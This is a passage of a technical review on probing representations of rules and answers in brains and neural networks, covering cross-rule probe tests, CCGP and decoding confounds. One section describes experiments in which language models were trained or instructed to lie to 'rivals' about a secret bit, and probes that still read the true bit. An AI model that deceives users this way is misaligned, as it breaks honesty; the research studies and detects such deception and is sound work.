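| Item | Animal rule | Size rule | Item effect | Interaction (animal, size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0, 0 |
| spoon | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0, 0 |
| mouse | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1, −1 |
| wardrobe | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1, +1 |

Each rule gives "yes" for half of the words, so the grand mean and the rule effects are zero. Half of the variation is in the item effect and comes entirely from the congruent words. The other half is in the interaction and comes entirely from the incongruent words. Under a full reversal, every item is "yes" once and "no" once, so all item effects are zero and all the variation in the active answer is in the interaction.

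If an internal state is only the sum of an item part and a rule part, no linear probe can read answers that change in opposite directions for different items when the rule changes. The probe's score is then also the sum of an item part and a rule part, so changing the rule moves the score by the same amount for every item. But when the rule changes from "bigger than a shoebox?" to "smaller than a shoebox?", the score has to fall for "horse", whose answer changes from "yes" to "no", and rise for "mouse", whose answer changes from "no" to "yes".

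Switching from the animal rule to the size rule changes the answer for "mouse" from yes to no and for "wardrobe" from no to yes. If the internal state is additive, meaning that it contains word and rule information but no interaction between them, a linear probe can still get three of these four cases right, or 75%. The answers for "horse" and "spoon" stay the same under both rules, so adding these words lets the probe get seven of eight cases right. An accuracy of 85% for the active answer is therefore not good evidence that the system has combined word and rule, because an additive state allows 87.5%. Separate scores for each type of word under each rule are more informative, because a probe on an additive state will fail almost completely on one of these combinations.

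A nonlinear probe could combine the item and rule parts, and so could later layers of the network. So the network can answer correctly even if the state in an early layer is additive. But in a language model that answers "yes" or "no", the interaction between item and rule has to appear by the final layer, because the step from there to the choice between the two words is essentially linear.

### Parallel changes

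Researchers can also look for an interaction by comparing how each item's state changes when the rule switches. For every item, they subtract the state under rule one from the state under rule two. The parallelism score is the average cosine similarity between these difference vectors, over all pairs of items. If there is no interaction, the rule change moves every item's state in the same direction by the same distance, and the score is 1.

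For example, suppose the state has two units, and switching from the animal rule to the size rule changes the state for "mouse" by (2, 1) and the state for "wardrobe" by (2, −1). The rule effect is the shared change of 2 in the first unit, and the interaction is the opposite changes of 1 in the second. The cosine similarity between the two change vectors is (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.6.

The interaction can be present and important even when the score is high. If the changes were (10, 1) and (10, −1), the score would be 0.98, but the second unit could still separate "yes" from "no" for both words. The score mostly compares the size of the interaction with that of the rule effect, so researchers should also report the size of the interaction itself.

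### Why a system might want either kind of state

Additive states make it easy to apply old knowledge to new combinations. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* illustrates this with a circle and a triangle that can each be red or blue. If shape and colour add independently, the four resulting states form the corners of a square. A linear probe trained to tell circles from triangles using only red stimuli then also works on blue ones. Its accuracy on the colour left out of training is called the cross-condition generalisation performance, or CCGP.

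A straight line can produce only 14 of the 16 ways to label the square's four corners "yes" or "no". In the other two, opposite corners share a label and neighbouring corners get different labels, which is what happens when colour reverses the rule for shape. If an interaction between shape and colour lifts one corner out of the plane, a flat surface can produce all 16 labellings. But if the interaction is large, the difference between circle and triangle may no longer point the same way for red and blue, and a probe trained on one colour may fail on the other.

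The same choice appears in psychological theories of how people represent tasks. Badre (2024), in *Cognitive Control*, contrasts compositional representations, which people assemble from reusable parts, with integrated ones, which are specific to a task and its context. Reusable parts help people learn new tasks quickly, but tasks that share parts can interfere with each other. For example, someone who talks while typing a message may say a word she meant to type, because both activities use the same knowledge of words. Badre cites brain-imaging work by Cole and colleagues that trained probes to identify parts of a task from activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex. The probes carried over between familiar and new combinations of those parts.

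Learning can make a brain's representation of context more reusable across different stimuli. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* followed cells as animals learned a task in which colour set the context for judging shapes. Blue and green signalled the two contexts in one set of stimuli, and pink and khaki did so in another. Early in learning, a cell's preference for one context in the first set did not predict its preference in the second (correlation −0.15, not significant). By the end, the correlation was 0.37, and a linear probe for context trained on one set worked on the other.

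### Similarity analysis

Averaging states works well when every cell of the table has a clean recording. Brain recordings are noisier, and researchers often want to know what a person's brain activity represents on a single trial. Representational similarity analysis can estimate this from the pattern of similarities between conditions.

In the version used in the experiments below, a decoder first tries to identify the exact combination of item and rule from the brain activity on a trial. It gives a probability for each combination. Its mistakes are informative, because it tends to confuse combinations that produce similar activity. A regression then tests which shared features explain the probabilities. For a trial with "mouse" under the size rule, the predictors would be:

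| Possible combination | Same item | Same rule | Same response | Conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse, animal rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| spoon, animal rule | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| mouse, animal rule | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| wardrobe, animal rule | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| horse, size rule | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| spoon, size rule | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| mouse, size rule | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| wardrobe, size rule | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

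Each column is one line of a model matrix, which has a row and a column for every combination. The conjunction column is the product of the other three, so it is 1 only for the combination that the person saw. If the decoder often misclassifies the trial as "mouse" under the animal rule, the item coefficient rises. The conjunction coefficient is positive only if the correct combination gets a higher probability than the other three columns explain.

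The active answer is part of the interaction between item and rule, as the calculation for the four words showed. Including the response as a separate predictor therefore helps to distinguish the answer from anything else specific to that pairing.

If the regression uses raw probabilities, it can find a conjunction even when the decoder used only separate information about item and rule. Suppose there are two items and two rules, and the decoder identifies the item with 80% confidence and, independently, the rule with 80% confidence. It gives the correct combination a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, the two that share one feature with it 0.16 each, and the remaining one 0.04. A purely additive regression could fit these values exactly only if 0.64 + 0.04 equaled 0.16 + 0.16. It doesn't, so the regression needs a conjunction term. Taking logarithms removes the problem in this example. Researchers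 can also run the whole procedure on simulated additive states to see how large a conjunction the procedure itself produces.

### Conjunctions in brain recordings

The experiments below used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. EEG gives little information about where in the brain the activity comes from, but it can follow changes over a few milliseconds.

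In *EEG Decoding Reveals the Strength and Temporal Dynamics of Goal-Relevant Representations*, Hubbard, Kikumoto and Mayr (2019) looked for a rule effect that did not depend on the item. A spoken cue told 20 people whether to judge the colour of one pattern or the tilt of another. Each task had two cues ("color" and "hue", or "tilt" and "lean"), so the decoder could identify the task separately from the word that signalled it. The decoder could also identify the task for target locations and responses it had not been trained on, as expected if part of the task signal is additive. People with a stronger task signal tended to respond faster.

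The analysis did not include a term for the combination of rule, stimulus and response. *Conjunctive Representations that Integrate Stimuli, Responses, and Rules* (Kikumoto and Mayr, 2020) added one. In its task, a circle appeared in one corner of a square frame, and people pressed one of four keys arranged in the same layout. The rule determined how to get from the circle's corner to the correct key. Under the vertical rule, for example, people had to press the bottom-left key when the circle was at the top left.

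The first experiment had 20 participants and used vertical, horizontal and diagonal rules, which made 12 combinations of rule and location. The second had 21 participants and replaced the diagonal rule with clockwise and counterclockwise rules, which made 16 combinations. Every pairing of location and key there occurred under two rules, so Kikumoto and Mayr could distinguish a link between location and key from a conjunction of location, key and rule.

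In both experiments, information about the rule appeared before the circle did, followed by strong information about the circle's location and then about the response. The conjunction appeared soon after the circle and lasted until the response. On average it was weaker than the separate features, but it was the strongest predictor of how quickly someone responded on a given trial. In the second experiment, conjunctions with and without the rule independently predicted speed.

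The conjunctions were also related to a pattern in response times. People respond quickly when the rule and the response both repeat from the previous trial or both change, and more slowly when only one repeats. One explanation is that people store rule, stimulus and response together in an "event file", so reusing one part means separating it from the rest. If so, a strong conjunction on one trial should lead to greater slowing when only one part repeats on the next. Kikumoto and Mayr found this in both experiments, though in the second it held only for the conjunction that included the rule. None of the separate features predicted the slowing, which would be hard to explain if the conjunction measure were only a by-product of them.

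The regression's results depend on which predictors it includes. In the second experiment, the rule signal seemed to fade once the circle appeared, but it returned when the researchers removed the conjunction predictors. The rule and conjunction predictors overlap, and the original regression had attributed the shared part to the conjunction, so the fading doesn't necessarily mean that the brain had stopped representing the rule.

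*The role of conjunctive representations in prioritizing and selecting planned actions* (Kikumoto, Mayr and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence that a conjunction is more than preparation for a particular key press. Participants prepared two actions, one of which was more likely to be needed, and then learned which to carry out. While they waited to find out, conjunctions for both actions were weakly detectable, but neither key press was detectable. When the less likely action was required, participants were slower and made more errors if the conjunction for the other action was strong.

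These studies show that conjunctions accompany action selection and predict its speed. Because none of the studies manipulated the conjunctions, they don't establish that people need them to respond.

### Two associations for the same item

An item can also become linked to how much effort a trial is likely to need. In the Stroop task, where people name a word's ink colour, red ink might appear mostly on words for other colours. People could then learn to focus more on the ink when it is red. They could also learn which response usually goes with a given word, which requires no change in focus. Both kinds of learning would produce much the same reaction times.

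In *Adaptive behavior is guided by integrated representations of controlled and non-controlled information*, Huang, Ritz and Jiang (2026) analysed EEG data from 40 people who responded to the ink colour of four colour words. Word and ink matched on 75% of trials for one pair of colours and on 25% for the other. These proportions swapped in the second phase and swapped back in the third. The rule was always to respond to the ink, but the same red ink predicted conflict in one phase and agreement in another. The swaps therefore made it possible to separate each association from the colour or word itself, much as crossing items with rules separates an item from its label.

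The eight combinations of word and ink, each under both sets of proportions, gave 16 conditions. A similarity analysis included colour, word, whether the two matched, how often they matched, and the two associations. Both associations were detectable from about 250 to 700 milliseconds after the word appeared, and responses were faster when the signal for either was stronger. But the link with speed was not significant when the researchers measured time backwards from the response.

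Huang and colleagues also tested whether the two associations were represented in the same part of the EEG signal. They trained a decoder to find the dimensions that best distinguished one association, then tried to decode the other from those dimensions. Accuracy was above chance but lower than when they used the other association's own dimensions, so the two overlapped only partly. The overlap seemed to come from shared information about the colour, the word and the pair they belonged to.

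On trials where one association was strong, the other tended to be strong too. Huang and colleagues take this as support for a single task representation that contains both. The correlation is evidence against the idea that people use one association on some trials and the other on the rest. But a participant who is more alert on some trials could show stronger signals for two separate representations on those trials, so the correlation doesn't establish that there is only one.

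### Changing one cue in an artificial network

In an artificial network, a researcher can keep the stimulus the same, change one cue and compare the network's states layer by layer. Zhang, Senoussi and Verguts (2026), in *Attention to task structure for cognitive flexibility*, did this in small networks built for the purpose. One cue specified which feature to judge, such as colour or shape, and another specified which finger to respond with. Zhang and colleagues trained the networks on some pairs of cues and tested them on others.

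One study measured a layer's sensitivity to a cue by changing that cue and computing the cosine similarity between the layer's states before and after. A low similarity meant that the layer was sensitive to the cue. In a standard network, sensitivity to the feature cue and the finger cue was spread across the layers. In a network where the cues controlled which stimulus information could pass through, one part of the first layer responded mainly to the feature cue and another mainly to the finger cue, if training had covered enough combinations. Later layers seemed almost insensitive to both.

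This second kind of network also did better on new pairs of cues. After training on 12 of 16 pairs, networks that used cues to select information scored 76% to 95% on the remaining four, compared with 66% for the standard network. Separate sensitivity to each cue can't fully explain this, because performance on new pairs depended heavily on how well shared cues linked the training pairs, while cue sensitivity stayed almost the same.

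The measure can also miss changes that depend on the stimulus. According to their formula, Zhang and colleagues averaged a layer's states over all stimuli before calculating the cosine. Interactions average to zero over items, so averaging keeps the rule effect and discards the interaction. Suppose a late layer contains only the response, and changing the cue from colour to shape reverses half of the responses, with as many switching from "left" to "right" as from "right" to "left". The average stays the same, so the layer appears insensitive to the cue. Calculating a cosine for each stimulus before averaging would reveal the change.

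A large grand mean can also hide a change. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, even though the second unit changes sign. Subtracting the grand mean first gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1.

### Combinations that a model may never use

An exclusive-or is true when exactly one of two features is present. Under a full reversal, the active answer is the exclusive-or of the usual answer and the rule, up to a swap of "yes" and "no". Experiments with the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model, suggest that reading this combination from a model's states with a linear probe does not show that the model has applied the rule.

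The inputs were statements about where cities are, such as "The city of Chicago is not in Madagascar." Half of the statements began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained "not". Linear probes classified almost perfectly whether exactly one of the two features, "Alice" and "not", was present, although there was no obvious reason for the model to compute this. The result held for other arbitrary pairs of features. In a replication attempt with a different model and dataset, however, accuracy reached only 75% for the combination, compared with more than 90% for the separate features.

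Researchers who discussed the finding proposed two main explanations:

- **Side effects:** A model may compute one feature slightly differently when another is present, for example because both rely on the same attention heads. A small but regular difference is enough for a probe.
- **Possible later use:** A model may compute many combinations in its early layers because it can't yet tell which ones later layers will need.

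It is unclear from the discussion how much each explanation contributes, but under either explanation a probe can decode combinations that the model never uses. The combinations also seemed to account for less of the variation in the states than the separate features did.

That difference in size matters for probes trained under only one rule. Under that rule, the usual answer and its exclusive-or with the rule always agree, so a probe can't separate them and will learn a mixture. If both varied equally, their contributions would cancel once the rule changed, and the probe's accuracy would fall to 50%. In practice, probes often do much better, which fits the idea that the exclusive-or is usually the weaker signal. In the city experiment, a probe for whether a statement was true worked well when trained on Alice's statements and tested on Bob's, but less well when trained on statements without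 "not" and tested on statements with it.

A researcher who finds the active answer in a model's states should therefore compare it with a combination that is irrelevant to the task. Each prompt could begin with an unrelated name, and a second probe could look for the exclusive-or of the usual answer and that name. If both probes do equally well and their signals are equally strong, the first is little evidence that the model is following the rule.

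## Testing a probe under a rule it was not trained on

Under the animal rule, every word that names an animal has the answer "yes". A probe trained on states recorded under this rule may have learned to detect animals or to detect "yes", and more testing under the same rule can't distinguish the two. The cross-rule test applies the trained probe, unchanged, to states recorded under the size rule, where a mouse is still an animal but the answer is "no". Mallen and colleagues used this test with their Alice and Bob prompts.

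### The procedure

For the design with 80 nouns, the test has five steps:

1. Record the state for every noun under both rules and in both answer formats, at a position where the cue and the noun have both already appeared.
2. Train a probe on the 60 training words under the animal rule, using the animal-rule labels.
3. Test the probe on the 20 held-out words under the animal rule. If it fails here, there is nothing to transfer.
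4. Apply the same probe to the held-out words under the size rule, without retraining it or moving its cut-off.
5. Keep only the incongruent words and score the predictions twice, once against the animal-rule labels and once against the size-rule labels.

If the probe outputs "yes" for "mouse" in step 4, its prediction matches the animal-rule label but not the size-rule label. Because there are only two possible answers, the two scores on incongruent words always add up to 100%, so any other total means there is a mistake in the code.

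Including the congruent words would hide the result, just as it hides a person's failure to switch rules. Scored against the size-rule labels, a probe that detects animals gets 50% on all 20 held-out words, so it seems to carry no information about the new answers, but it gets 0% on the ten incongruent words. A probe that guessed separately on each word would get all ten wrong about once in a thousand tries, so 0% is strong evidence that the probe is still following the animal-rule label.

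The congruent words are still useful as a separate check. If the probe also scores 50% on them, something other than the label change caused it to fail.

One possible cause is that a new cue, just as fine-tuning can, shifts every word's score past the probe's cut-off, so the probe outputs "yes" for every word. Such a shift doesn't change AUROC. AUROC on the incongruent words, computed against the size-rule labels, would be near 0 if the probe follows the old label and near 1 if it follows the active answer.

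Ten incongruent words is a small test set, so the researcher can run the procedure four times, holding out a different 20 words each time, to test all 40 incongruent words. It is also worth training under the size rule and testing under the animal rule. The results for the two directions are best reported separately, because 100% in one and 0% in the other would average to 50%.

### Changing the words as well as the rule

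A probe may also have memorised the training words. A linear probe on a vector of 768 numbers can usually fit any assignment of "yes" and "no" to 60 words, so a perfect score on the training set is little evidence that the probe learned anything more general. Testing the probe under the old and new rules, on both the training words and new words, gives four tests. The table shows the expected accuracy against the active answer, on incongruent words only. The "old label" is the label under the training rule.

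| Test | Probe memorised the words | Probe detects the old label | Probe detects the active answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words, same rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New words, same rule | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Same words, other rule | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| New words, other rule | 50% | 0% | 100% |

A probe that memorised "mouse: yes" and one that detects animals in general both score 0% on the training words under the other rule, so that test can't distinguish them. Testing new words under the other rule distinguishes all three probes.

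Real probes often fall between these cases. A probe that responds about equally to the old label and the active answer would score near 50% on new incongruent words, as would a probe that memorised its training set. Testing both on new congruent words distinguishes them. The old label and the active answer agree on those words, so the mixed probe would classify them correctly, while the memorising probe would still score near 50%.

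In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the test with new items and another rule on Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter language model. They gave the model yes/no questions about basic facts, each followed by one of the two answers, and trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones. They then put a short conversation before questions the probe had not been trained on. In that conversation, the user announced that it was "opposite day", and two example questions received false answers.

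The model's own accuracy on such questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, so it was mostly following the new rule. The probe's scores also reversed, with false answers scoring as more "factual" than true ones. The announcement alone had weakened the separation between true and false answers, and the examples then reversed it. The probe was evidently closer to detecting the answer the model was supposed to give than to detecting truth.

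The opposite result, a probe that keeps giving the old label, doesn't by itself show that earlier practice had a lasting effect. A mouse is still an animal when the rule is about size, so the model might represent that without the practice. A control group can help separate the two explanations. *Persistent representation of a prior schema in the orbitofrontal cortex facilitates learning* (2026) describes rats that learned first a rule about whether odours matched and then one about which odour was present. After the switch, activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, still separated matching from non-matching trials, but not in rats that had learned only the second rule. For a language model, the equivalent control is a copy that was never fine-tuned on the first rule.

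### Cross-condition generalisation

The cross-rule test is a special case of cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP), which measures how accurate a probe is on conditions left out of its training. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) used CCGP in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* to describe brain recordings from monkeys. The researcher divides the conditions into two groups by some variable, trains a probe to tell the groups apart using some conditions from each, and tests it on the rest. CCGP is the probe's accuracy averaged over all the ways of choosing the training conditions. In an ordinary held-out test, the training set includes some trials from every condition.

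With the two answer formats pooled, the noun design has eight conditions (four types of word under each of two rules). For the variable "animal", four conditions contain animals and four do not. There are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to leave out one condition from each group, and the training set always includes both rules. The cross-rule test leaves out all four size-rule conditions, which is usually harder. A CCGP figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher says which conditions were left out. Leaving out a condition does not necessarily leave out its words, so the new-word test is still necessary.

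Ordinary decoding can be accurate when CCGP is poor. Bernardi and colleagues decoded the active rule from one prefrontal area with about 90% accuracy at a time when CCGP for the rule was at chance. This happens when each condition has its own pattern of activity and the conditions that share a rule have no pattern in common.

With only eight conditions, a left-out condition can easily fall on the correct side of the boundary by chance, and recording more trials of the same conditions won't change that. Bernardi and colleagues therefore moved the average pattern for each condition to a random position, kept the overall spread and the shape of the noise, and recalculated CCGP many times. They counted a result as above chance only if it was clearly higher than the values from these random arrangements.

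### From role to answer in a small network

Li and Webb ran a cross-rule test at every layer of a small transformer trained on their ABA and ABB puzzles, in which an example such as "cup hat cup" shows how to continue two further words. For this test, every prompt ended with the same two tokens, in either order, while the tokens in the example before them kept changing. The probe had to predict whether a particular one of the two was the correct answer. With "pen" and "dog" standing in for the two tokens, the cases are:

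| Final two words | Role of "pen" | Answer under ABA | Answer under ABB |
|---|---|---|---|
| pen dog | A | pen | dog |
| dog pen | B | dog | pen |

"Pen" is the answer under ABA exactly when it has role A, and under ABB exactly when it has role B. Switching the pattern therefore reverses every prompt's label, so all the prompts are incongruent and none needs to be removed. Li and Webb used 400 trials per pattern, trained a probe on one pattern, tested it on the other and averaged the results for the two directions. They scored each probe once by role and once by correct answer.

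| Layer | Accuracy by role | Accuracy by correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 71% | 29% |
| 6 | 27% | 73% |
| 7 to 11 | 0% | 100% |

A probe trained to find the correct answer tracked the role in the early layers and the answer from layer 7 onward. The figures for layers 5 and 6 could come from a mixture of the two, or from averaging different results from the two directions of testing.

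These probe scores are weaker evidence than they seem for Li and Webb's conclusion that the early layers represent role abstractly. The probes read the state at the final word, which is "dog" whenever "pen" has role A, so a probe could score 100% by role just by recognising the final word. When plotted, the early-layer states were also grouped by word.

Other evidence does show that the early layers carry a word's abstract role as well as its identity. Li and Webb compared pairs of examples such as "hat cup hat" (ABA) and "cup hat hat" (ABB), in which the third word is the same but has a different role. Three attention heads in an early layer carried this difference in role. Copying their output at the third word from one prompt into another shifted the network towards the answer that fit the source prompt's pattern. The heads' outputs were also similar across all examples of the same pattern,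 whatever the words.

The role-swap intervention, in which Li and Webb replaced one pattern's average vector with the other's, changes the state at this third word. They calculated each average from 1,000 prompts, using the same words for both patterns, and made the swap at every layer in new prompts. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the network then gave exactly the answer that the other pattern requires. It depended heavily on the training data:

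| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 200 different prompts | near 0% |
| 100,000 or more different prompts | 100% |
| Vocabulary of 100, two patterns | 5% |
| Vocabulary of 100, ten patterns | 95% |
| No tokens tied to one role | 98% |
| Every token tied to one role | near 0% |

The networks trained on 200 prompts couldn't solve new problems, so their low flip rate is unsurprising. The last row is more informative because those networks still scored near the ceiling on ordinary test problems. They had apparently learned which tokens went with which role. However, Li and Webb measured flips in these experiments on prompts that reversed the tokens' roles, and networks with a small vocabulary did badly on such prompts even without the intervention. Part of the drop may therefore reflect a general failure on unfamiliar prompts.

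The flip rate can also change after accuracy has stopped improving. With a vocabulary of 100, it rose sharply from 5% when training continued long after the networks had learned the task. With a vocabulary of 50, the flip rate when accuracy levelled off was 0% for a 12-layer network and 96% for a two-layer network. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller network lacked the capacity for the shortcut that the larger one learned first.

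Networks with no attention also reached a flip rate of 100%, so the result doesn't depend on the transformer design. The effect was similar but weaker in a second task, where the networks had to complete sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" with "tall". A comparable intervention made them give the other person's attribute. Tying tokens to roles lowered the flip rate from 100% to 44%.

All of these are toy models. The standard network had about 90 million parameters and learned only short puzzles of arbitrary tokens. It also lacked two of the three kinds of attention head that earlier work had found in large pretrained models solving similar puzzles. A large language model might not change from role to answer at a clear point halfway through its layers.

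### What a score below chance means

The later layers of Li and Webb's network may still encode the role, even though the probe scored 0% for it there. Role and answer always agree under a single pattern, so training on one pattern can't favour either as the probe's target. The probe's direction will depend mostly on whichever is more prominent in the states. If the answer is more prominent, the probe can score 0% for role even though another probe could read the role perfectly.

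Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. Gemma-2-9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters, learned from rewards during training to tell allies the true bit and rivals the opposite one. The letters that stood for 0 and 1 changed on every trial, so the correct bit did not predict the letter the model had to produce.

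The trained model lied to rivals every time. At its final layer, a probe for the true bit trained only on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. Measured against the answer the model was supposed to give, the same probe's AUROC was 0.994, because the two figures must add up to 1. Describing a score as "below chance" is therefore incomplete without naming the label it refers to. A score far from 0.5 in either direction means the probe has found something related to both labels, whereas a score near 0.5 may mean it has found nothing.

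Jayabahu then trained a second probe for the true bit on ally and rival trials together. Its AUROC on the same rival trials was 1.000, so the true bit was still readable from the states where the first probe had seemed to show that it was lost. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, which may account for some of the improvement. The bit was also written in the prompt, so the probe may have detected a copy of the input. In another version of the experiment, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which is hard to explain by simple copying. But no model that Jayabahu tested on this version reliably lied to rivals.

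The probe results also depended on the model's behaviour. Instead of reversing the bit for rivals, two models trained on the same game gave them the same answer whatever the bit was, so they lied about half the time. Their probes, trained on ally trials, still tracked the true bit on rival trials, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. An overall lying rate of 50% would not have revealed the constant answer, but separate rates for bits of 0 and 1 did.

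The result can depend on which probe the researcher trains, even within one network. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B several differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, without changing its weights. For one wording, Jayabahu compared a probe trained on that wording's ally trials with a probe trained on another wording's ally trials. Both scored 100% on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials their AUROCs for the true bit were 0.080 and 0.986, respectively. Retraining the probe for each prompt or model can therefore produce differences that come from the probe. Reporting one fixed probe alongside the retrained ones makes this easier to detect.

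Two rules can share a direction even when a probe trained under one does poorly under the other. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on true and false statements that came after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. Its AUROC on ordinary true and false statements was about 0.28, well below chance. But a single probe trained on all of their datasets worked well on each one, so there was a shared direction that the first probe hadn't learned.

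The angle between two probes' directions is a poor guide to whether one will transfer. In experiments by Ying and colleagues, the ordinary cosine similarity between directions explained 56% of the variation in transfer, while a version weighted by how much the test states varied in each direction explained 98%. The weighted version is essentially the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so it ignores differences between the probes that don't affect those scores.

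When labels are available for both rules, training the probe on both can fix the problem, but only for those rules. Lampinen and colleagues retrained their probe with opposite-day prompts in the training set, so that it detected true answers with or without the instruction. They then inserted a conversation in which the model appeared to discuss its own consciousness. The new probe still worked on general science questions, but its scores reversed again on questions about the model's consciousness.

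## Ruling out difficulty, cue wording and response as explanations

Researchers also train probes to identify the active rule, but in a language model a probe may be able to do this from the prompt's wording alone. If every size-rule prompt contains the word "shoebox" and no animal-rule prompt does, a probe can score 100% by detecting that word, even if the model ignores the question. The two rules may also differ in how hard they are, how confident the system is in its answers and which response it prepares, and any of these differences is enough for a probe to tell the rules apart.

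### When people disagree about which rule is harder

Todd, Nystrom and Cohen pointed out in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis* (2013) that difficulty can mislead a decoder even when two rules are equally hard on average. Their argument concerns functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. The fMRI signal often grows with the time a person spends on a trial (*Interpreting response time effects in functional imaging studies*, 2014). A slower rule can therefore produce a stronger signal even if the brain handles both rules in the same way.

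Suppose 20 people apply two rules, and one brain region is more active when the task is harder. Ten people find rule one harder and ten find rule two harder. The region's signal averages 12 under the harder rule and 10 under the easier one, with normally distributed trial-to-trial noise with a standard deviation of 1.

| Participants | Signal under rule one | Signal under rule two | Difference | Decoder accuracy |
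|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 who find rule one harder | 12 | 10 | +2 | 84% |
| 10 who find rule two harder | 10 | 12 | −2 | 84% |
| All 20 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 84% |

An ordinary analysis finds no effect because the differences cancel when averaged across people. A decoder fitted to each person puts its cut-off at 11 and classifies 84% of each person's trials correctly. It treats a strong signal as a sign of rule one in the first ten people and of rule two in the other ten. Its accuracy is the same in both groups, so averaging the accuracies hides that the effect runs in opposite directions.

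Counterbalancing cue colours across participants, like counterbalancing answer keys, doesn't solve this problem, because a decoder can still learn which rule red signals for each participant.

Todd and colleagues found the problem in their own experiment. They seemed able to decode the rule from activity in prefrontal cortex, although they found nothing there with an ordinary analysis. When they controlled for differences in reaction time between the rules, they could no longer decode the rule. *fMRI*, a Discover blog post about the paper, quotes them as objecting only to the claim that a region "represents" something, not to the claim that its activity can predict behaviour.

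Signals related to difficulty also seem to be widespread in the brain. In *Behavior can be decoded across the cortex when individual differences are considered*, Nakuci, Yeon and colleagues (2024) gave 50 people a perceptual task and fitted a separate model to each person. The models could decode reaction time and confidence from areas across the cortex.

### Removing the effect of reaction time

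Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014) replied to Todd and colleagues in *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis*. They removed the effect of reaction time from their own data in two ways, and could still decode the rule almost as well as before. They agreed that decoders are more likely than ordinary analyses to give misleading results, but thought this was a poor reason to return to a less sensitive method.

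Later studies have also found decoding that reaction time doesn't explain. *Hierarchical Representation of Multistep Tasks in Multiple-Demand and Default Mode Networks* (2020) added reaction-time differences to its analysis, and the main results stayed the same. In *Decomposing Cognitive Processes in the mPFC during Self-Thinking* (2025), people responded more slowly when a task concerned themselves than when it concerned someone else. A decoder distinguished these conditions with 63.1% accuracy, but a decoder trained to distinguish slow blocks of trials from fast ones scored 51.7%, close to guessing. The confound Todd and colleagues described evidently doesn't affect every dataset, so researchers have to check for it each time.

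One way to control for reaction time is balancing, or comparing only trials with similar reaction times. *Neural Congruency Effects in the Multi-Source Interference Task Vanish in Healthy Youth* (2013) did this with congruent and incongruent trials. The difference in activity between the two trial types in one frontal region was significantly smaller when reaction times were matched.

The alternative is regression. For each voxel j, the researcher fits

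hⱼ = aⱼ + bⱼt + eⱼ,

where hⱼ is the signal and t is the reaction time, and then trains the decoder on the remainder eⱼ.

Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, tested both methods in simulations and by decoding people's gender from brain scans while controlling for brain size. They found that balancing the data after collection made the decoder look too accurate, because the discarded cases tended to be the ones that were hard to classify. Regression on the whole dataset made the decoder look too inaccurate, and sometimes pushed its accuracy below chance.

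Regression on the whole dataset can push accuracy below chance because it may leave almost exactly zero difference between the two groups. If the training portion contains a small accidental difference in one direction, the test portion must contain the opposite difference, so the decoder predicts the wrong group. The bias disappeared when Snoek and colleagues repeated the regression within each round of training and testing, which means estimating aⱼ and bⱼ from the training data and applying them unchanged to the test data.

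Removing the effect of reaction time can also remove part of what the researcher wants to measure. Hubbard and colleagues found that people with a stronger task signal tended to respond faster, so reaction time may partly result from how well someone has adopted the rule. Snoek and colleagues note that what one researcher treats as a confound may be what another wants to measure.

### Two colours for each rule

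*Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network* (Karimi-Rouzbahani, Rich and Woolgar, 2026) uses a task that separates the rule from the stimulus, the cue and the response. The multiple-demand network is a set of frontal and parietal areas that are active during many kinds of difficult task. A stimulus appeared in one of four positions, and people pressed one of four buttons according to one of two memorised rules. The colour of a central square indicated which rule to use, and each rule had two colours, which varied between participants. Every colour appeared equally often with every position, and the choice between inner and outer buttons was independent of the rule.

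The researchers scanned 30 people, who answered correctly on 81% of trials. They excluded incorrect trials and modelled each remaining trial as lasting until the response, which accounts for time on task but perhaps not for effort.

Decoders found the rule in three of the network's four areas, with Bayes factors between 74 and 12,000, and the result for the fourth was inconclusive. They found clear evidence of the response in only one of the four. Early visual cortex also carried information about the rule (Bayes factor 23), so the decoder may have been detecting the colour of the square.

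Having two colours per rule doesn't by itself prevent this. If the four colours produce four distinct patterns of activity, a linear decoder can usually learn to separate any two of them from the other two. Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues pooled the two colours of each rule for this analysis, and they don't report training the decoder on one colour from each rule and testing it on the other.

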